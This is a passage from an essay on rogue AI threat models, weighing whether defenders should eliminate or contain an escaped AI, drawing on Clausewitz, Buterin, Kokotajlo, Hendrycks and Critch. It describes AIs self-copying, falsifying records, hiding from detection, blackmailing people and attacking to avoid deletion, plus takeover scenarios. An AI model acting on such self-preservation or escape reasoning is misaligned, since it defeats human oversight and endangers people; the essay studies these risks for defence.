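Real searches are rarely independent, because they tend to miss the same places. If the first search missed copies on disconnected disks, or in a country that refuses to cooperate, the second will miss them too. The chance then stays at 9% however often defenders repeat the search. They would learn more by searching somewhere new, or by using the AI's records to trace where it sent copies, provided that it had not falsified those records.

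Defenders can also wait and see whether the AI returns. Suppose again that there is an even chance that a copy remains, and that a surviving copy has a 10% chance of revealing itself each month. After six months with no sign of the AI, the chance that a copy remains is still 35%, and after two years it is 7%. An AI that was deliberately avoiding detection would be less likely to reveal itself, so the defenders could conclude much less from the same two years without a sign.

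## Whether defenders must eliminate a rogue AI

Since defenders can rarely be sure of finding every copy of a rogue AI, they need a good reason to attempt elimination when they could go on blocking its attacks. Clausewitz's argument from repeated attack gives them one, if we restate it for software:

1. A rogue AI that survives will keep attacking.
2. Each attack has some chance of doing harm that nobody can undo.
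3. The AI does not tire, give up or make peace.
4. Nothing from outside will remove it.
5. Defenders can eliminate it at less risk than they would run by continuing to parry.

If all five premises are true, defenders must eliminate the AI. The first four alone show only that parrying will probably fail eventually. Someone who accepts those four but thinks a strike would be even more dangerous should conclude that the defenders are in serious trouble, and should not urge them to strike. The writers on AI discussed below don't use Clausewitz's terms, so matching their views to these premises requires interpretation.

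### Whether it would keep attacking

A rogue AI is out of its developers' control, but it will not necessarily keep attacking people. If its aim is as narrow as that of the Hugging Face attackers, it may stop once it has achieved it.

The usual reply is that almost any lasting aim gives an AI reasons to keep taking things from people. It needs computing power, which costs money, and it has to stop people from shutting it down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares such an AI to North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It argues that an advanced AI could steal on a larger scale, copy itself into scattered data centers, and blackmail people whose private messages it had read.

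An AI may also attack because it expects people to delete it. As *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out, an AI that wants to survive will prefer even a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. It might also overrate its chances. Some of the first rogue AIs could therefore attack while still weaker than humanity, and defenders could learn from the attacks that fail.

For the same reason, a hunt could provoke the attack that defenders want to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values a successful takeover at 100, being left alone at 10 and deletion at 0. A takeover attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and otherwise ends in deletion. As long as people leave the AI alone, it does better to stay quiet, because the attempt is worth only 2 on average. Once it learns that they are about to delete it, it does better to attack. Defenders who plan to eliminate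 a quiet AI should therefore keep the plan off any network it might be reading.

Leaving a quiet AI alone is also risky, because it may be waiting until it is stronger. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, the AI that ends up in control spends about three months covering empty land with factories before it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The arithmetic of repeated attacks would not apply to such an AI, because it needs to attack only once, but defenders would have even more reason to act early.

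### Whether defenses can improve fast enough

People can repair the harm from most attacks. A bank can refund its customers, and a company can restore its files from a backup. The second premise concerns attacks that could kill much of the population or leave people unable to resist the next one. Defenders' chances of holding out against these depend largely on whether defense or attack improves faster.

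Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage where it matters most. A virus copies itself, and developing a cure takes much longer than releasing the virus. Power and water companies often leave old software unpatched for years or even decades, sometimes because the system cannot stop for an update or the software's maker has gone out of business. A hacker could make internet-connected thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, and the resulting surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace.

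Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the opposite case in *My response to AI 2027*. He complains that the AI 2027 scenario gives its leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are. Against a biological attack, he would clean indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light, warn infected people within hours, and strengthen their immune systems. He roughly guesses that these measures would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 in total. An airborne disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would then spread to fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

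The measures achieve this only if they reach nearly everyone. If half of all transmission happens in buildings without the new filters and lamps, treating the air cuts transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The whole package then cuts it by a factor of about 7, and each patient still infects two others. Buterin replies that in a world where the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps. That is a fair answer to the scenario, but it is less reassuring if a dangerous AI appears before anyone has such a capable assistant.

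Buterin expects defenders to win in computer security in the long run, when developers can use AI to find a program's bugs before releasing it. Until then, an attacker with the only good bug finder would have the advantage. His evidence for the long-run forecast is thin, a trend line of bugs per thousand lines of code taken from an AI-generated survey, and he admits to being more optimistic than most experts. Even if he is right about new software, people have to install it. The Conficker worm was still running on nearly a million computers years after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used.

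Buterin's case has three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, including defenses against disease and drones, and the AI must not control all of those authorities. The AI must be unable to hack all their defenses at once. It must not dominate public information so completely that nobody prepares.

#### Who would build the defenses

The AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Eliezer Yudkowsky both said in 2022 that they doubted passive defense would be enough. Yudkowsky repeated his doubts in the LessWrong discussion that Kokotajlo (2025) opened with *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He asked why, if defensive AI always stays ahead, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. His examples show that people often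 neglect defenses they could build, which is a different problem from being unable to build them.

Kokotajlo's main objection is that the attacker might be designing the defenses. In the scenario's worst ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The leading AI could then fund many showy defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested a test: the company could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas and be suspicious if the AI had missed a great one. Kokotajlo answered that outsiders could already list reforms OpenAI is not making, and that this convinces hardly anyone that OpenAI is evil. Lukas Finnveden replied that a whole company has far more power over its own AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo then conceded that a company united in distrusting its AI would be in a different position.

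They also disagreed about how far behind a loyal AI could be and still help. Kokotajlo fears that six months would be too far, while Davidson thinks it would be fine because equipping buildings and taking over the world would both take years. His reasoning seems right for lamps and filters, but a hacker with a six-month lead could do a great deal of damage within hours.

Buterin himself considers defense unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead of the others. In an interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, he explained that the ratio between competitors stays the same if all of them grow exponentially, but widens if the growth rate rises. For example, if capability doubles every six months, a developer with a six-month lead is always twice as capable as its closest rival. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

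#### People as a barrier

People can also serve as a barrier where software might fail. Suppose five people must each agree before anyone can open a store of dangerous pathogens, and an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one of them. If their decisions are independent, it has a 0.03% chance of persuading all five. This protects well against one attempt, but if the AI makes 1,000 attempts on different stores, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. It also protects poorly if the AI can forge a single order that all five obey.

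The second premise is therefore plausible for an AI that can design pathogens or attack power grids, but doubtful for one that steals money. The disagreement about whether defenses would catch up is mainly about how quickly people would adopt them and whether they would have trustworthy AI to help.

### Starving a rogue AI

A rogue AI does not get tired or homesick, but it has to keep finding computing power. Defenders could wear it down by containment, without a counterstroke, if they made computing power too expensive to buy or too hard to steal.

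Suppose an AI runs 1,000 copies in rented data centers at $200 a day each, and each copy earns or steals $250 a day. The AI makes a profit of $50,000 a day and can afford to grow. If banks and cloud companies then make fraud harder, so that each copy brings in only $150, the AI loses $50,000 a day. With $1 million in reserve, it can keep every copy running for 20 days, after which it has to start shutting them down, even if the defenders haven't found any of them.

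The most capable AIs may be the easiest to deprive of the hardware they run on, because they need many specialized chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track shipments of these chips and to locate them using features built into the chips. They propose this mainly to keep chips from terrorists and hostile states, but the same records would help keep chips from a rogue AI.

A smaller AI can run on hijacked computers without paying rent, and a stored copy needs no computing power. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less hardware, so a model that needs a data center today may run on an office computer in a few years. Some people might host a rogue AI willingly, for pay or out of sympathy. Exhaustion therefore does less lasting damage to a rogue AI than to an army like Napoleon's, which could not recover the men it lost in Russia. An AI that has run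 out of computing power can resume unchanged once somebody runs a stored copy.

Defenders can contain a rogue AI instead of eliminating it, but they have to keep the containment in place. They also need nearly everyone who sells computing power to cooperate, since a single careless provider could keep the AI running.

### Threats and bargains

The wars Clausewitz studied usually ended when one side decided to make peace. A rogue AI might also make peace if it has something to lose or people have something to offer it.

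Buterin thinks an AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if there were a good chance that the attack would partly fail. Suppose, for example, that the AI values its present position at 60, a complete takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It would attack only if its chance of success were above 60%. A fugitive AI that expects to be deleted would attack however small its chance of success. Deterrence therefore works better on an AI that is already well placed than on one that defenders are hunting.

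GideonF, a participant in the LessWrong discussion, imagined three rival AIs planning to divide the world, and suggested that one of them might do better by helping people defeat the other two in return for 80% of everything. Thane Ruthenis replied that people cannot make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, because they could neither verify nor enforce it. In Ruthenis's view, the AI would turn on people as soon as it no longer needed them, and if it gave them tools for checking its promises, it would design those tools to mislead them. Finnveden did not think such a deal was certain to fail, but he doubted that humanity would credibly offer such a large share.

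Ruthenis's argument is convincing for an AI that can outwit every check people devise, but it does not cover weaker ones. Suppose a weaker AI offers to reveal where its copies are if people agree to store one of them instead of deleting it. Investigators could visit each location and confirm that a copy was there, but they would have trouble finding out whether the AI had revealed all of its copies or only 100 out of 110. It is also unclear whether the copy making the offer could commit the others to it.

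Defenders should therefore use a bargain to gain information, and sometimes time, without relaxing their defenses. The claim that the AI will never give up or make peace is too strong in general, but defenders would usually be unwise to count on it doing either.

### Help from outside

In 1762 the death of Russia's empress took one of Frederick's enemies out of the war, which he could not have done himself. Defenders facing a rogue AI have less reason to hope their enemies will fall out with each other. Finnveden expects that several superintelligences hostile to people would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and then divide the gains.

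Progress in AI is a more realistic source of help. In July 2025 Buterin noted that the length of task an AI could complete on its own had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, an escaped AI that could not improve itself would fall behind the newest models by a factor of about 11 in two years. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, which would make the factor about 50. Task length is only a rough measure of how well an AI could attack or defend, and defenders would have to use the newer models. Still, a rogue AI could grow weaker relative to defenders over time, as an army does in an exhausting campaign. Kokotajlo allows that it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to have bad aims, as long as the most powerful ones do not.

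Whether defenders must eliminate an escaped AI depends on whether it can improve. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if all that work sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. But this would take enormous computing power, which an AI running on stolen machines would find hard to get. Defenders may therefore be able to wait for the AI to become obsolete, but only if they can limit its computing power.

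### When a strike does more harm than the AI

The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook, because almost any means of stopping something can seem justified once people have called it an existential threat. Suppose that a rogue AI has a 5% chance of destroying civilization in the next ten years, and that shutting down the world's internet would reduce this to 3%. If the shutdown had a 4% chance of causing a comparable collapse, people would be safer leaving the internet on. Nuclear pulses would also have to remove more risk than they added, and they would probably do worse than a shutdown because several nuclear powers would be watching.

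A developer that deletes a misbehaving AI from its own servers easily passes the test, because the main harm is lost work. So the fifth premise is usually true at first, but it may become false within days if the AI copies itself elsewhere.

#### Pivotal acts

Some people would strike before any AI escaped. Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" means a single step large enough to keep anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets out the reasoning as he had heard it from dozens of people:

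1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of the intellectual work that people do, could kill everyone unless its makers are extremely careful.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the others.

Critch, an AI researcher, accepts the first two steps, though he says the world, not one group, lets the other projects continue. He rejects the third because the group does not have to act alone. It could show influential outsiders what its AI can do, and they could help bring in regulation. He also thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Other companies would fear an attack and race harder. The group would have to hire people willing to fight the rest of the world, and such people might soon distrust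 one another. If they got the weapon, they would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them.

One reader answered Critch that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favor a pivotal act mostly do so because they think governments won't act in time. Both sides can cite later events. The attack on Hugging Face was a public demonstration of the kind Critch hoped would persuade outsiders, and it led to calls for regulation. But the federal guide that followed is voluntary, and the kill-switch bills had poor prospects.

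Critch wants humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AGI leaks onto the internet. But he objects to AI companies building these weapons for use against one another. Since non-nuclear devices have a short range, defenders would first have to find the machines running the AGI.

Slower AI development might not make a pivotal act any safer. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* warns that if development is slower, such an act could be bloody, people might delay it until it was bloodier still, and the worst of the human contenders might carry it out.

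#### Sabotage between states

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if that project threatens to give the rival a monopoly on power or to escape everyone's control. The sabotage could range from hacking that spoils a training run to missile strikes on data centers. They hope the threat alone will deter such projects, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep it stable, they recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let others see into them.

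Sabotage of this kind is a preventive attack rather than a counterstroke, because the state strikes before it has been attacked. It is attractive because a data center can be found, whereas an escaped AI may not be. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that once one powerful AI is loose, people may be unable to regain control. But a government would be striking on suspicion, perhaps at a nuclear power, over an AI that might never have escaped.

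Two RAND essays propose less aggressive ways to keep the peace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter hostile states armed with AI, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Their paper is about aggression by states, so it only indirectly supports parrying a rogue AI. An industry that can keep working through a Chinese cyberattack would probably also cope better with a rogue AI's attack.

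### New rogue AIs

Eliminating one rogue AI does not prevent the next. Other developers may make the same mistake, someone may release an AI on purpose, or thieves may steal a model and lose control of it. Defense has to continue anyway, so elimination might seem to gain very little.

The opposite is closer to the truth if rogue AIs that nobody removes stay dangerous, because they then accumulate. Suppose that *a* new ones appear each year, that each stays dangerous for *t* years, and that each has a chance *h* of causing a catastrophe in any year it is active. On average *at* of them are active at once, and as long as the risk is small, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about

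*a* × *t* × *h*.

The table uses invented values of two new rogue AIs a year and a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe from each.

| How long each AI stays dangerous | Number active at once | Chance of a catastrophe within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | 20 after 10 years, 40 after 20 | 39% | 86% |
| Two years | 4 | 16% | 32% |
| Six months | 1 | 5% | 9% |
| One month | Usually none | 0.8% | 1.6% |

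The second row could describe a world in which nobody hunts rogue AIs but each becomes obsolete after two years. Prompt elimination is still much better than waiting, although eliminating any one rogue AI doesn't end the threat. The formula also shows that halving the number of new rogue AIs, or the harm each can do, reduces total harm as much as removing them twice as fast. How defenders should divide their effort therefore depends on which of these is easiest.

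Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that hunting every threat would require surveillance by some dominant power, and that a capable AI could take over that system and use it against people. Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where it is possible, but he points out that we deal with murder by hunting murderers, because we cannot give everybody body armor.

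His comparison fits recurring rogue AIs better than Clausewitz's wars do. Police keep arresting murderers even though they never expect to catch the last one. But a murderer cannot copy himself, so catching him removes the danger he posed, while disabling a rogue AI may remove only one copy. Buterin's worry about surveillance also applies to police, and societies have handled it by limiting what police may do. They would need similar limits on anyone with the power to search and disable computers everywhere.

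*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) sets out what individuals, companies and governments could do to build resilience in "a world of normal AI accidents". In its scenarios, even a modest advantage in a country's resilience can grow into a decisive one over time. If Jackson is right, much of the spending on defense would be worthwhile even if no AI ever went rogue.

The positions are closer together than the language of sheep and wolves suggests:

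| Writer | What they would mainly rely on | What they would add or allow |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Strong defenses spread among many hands | Slowing the most advanced AI, perhaps by a treaty on hardware |
| Kokotajlo | Making sure the most powerful AIs have good aims | Armor where it is feasible, and international control of AGI development |
| Critch | Regulation with broad support | Emergency means of destroying hardware, kept out of AI companies' hands |
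| Hendrycks and colleagues | Threats of sabotage between states | Control of chips and better security for models |

None of them proposes leaving a dangerous AI free and only defending against its attacks. They disagree mostly about who should have the power to strike and whether people would be wise to depend on that power.

### When to eliminate and when to contain

Defenders must eliminate a rogue AI when it can do irreparable harm, it is gaining on their defenses, and they can destroy it with a strike that would do much less damage than the AI would. An AI that can design a pathogen and is running in rented data centers in two cooperative countries meets all three conditions. The defenders should act quickly, because the last condition becomes harder to meet each day the AI copies itself.

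Containment is enough when the AI can do only repairable harm, or when it depends on something that defenders can withhold. A program that runs scams from hijacked home computers and cannot improve itself does repairable harm, so defenders can block it, clean the machines they find and accept that some copies will survive. Defenders may also be able to contain a far more dangerous AI if it needs thousands of chips and governments know where those chips are. They would have to deny it the chips until newer defenses made it harmless, and check periodically that it still needed them.

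In the first hours, defenders may not know which kind of AI they are facing. Cutting its network access and blocking new copies are useful first steps for both containment and elimination, despite the risk of warning other copies.

Neither approach works once the most capable AI in the world has turned against people and already runs the systems they would use to fight it. Kokotajlo expects even this to be messier than the quick extinction in *AI 2027*, but still thinks humanity's prospects would be grim. Much the same is true of a less powerful AI that has spread so widely that people could remove it only by wrecking the networks and power supplies they depend on. They could still parry its attacks, and each month they held out might bring a better weapon or a mistake by the AI. But they would have had to take the steps that could have prevented this before the AI escaped, such as keeping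 several developers level with one another or delaying the most dangerous systems.
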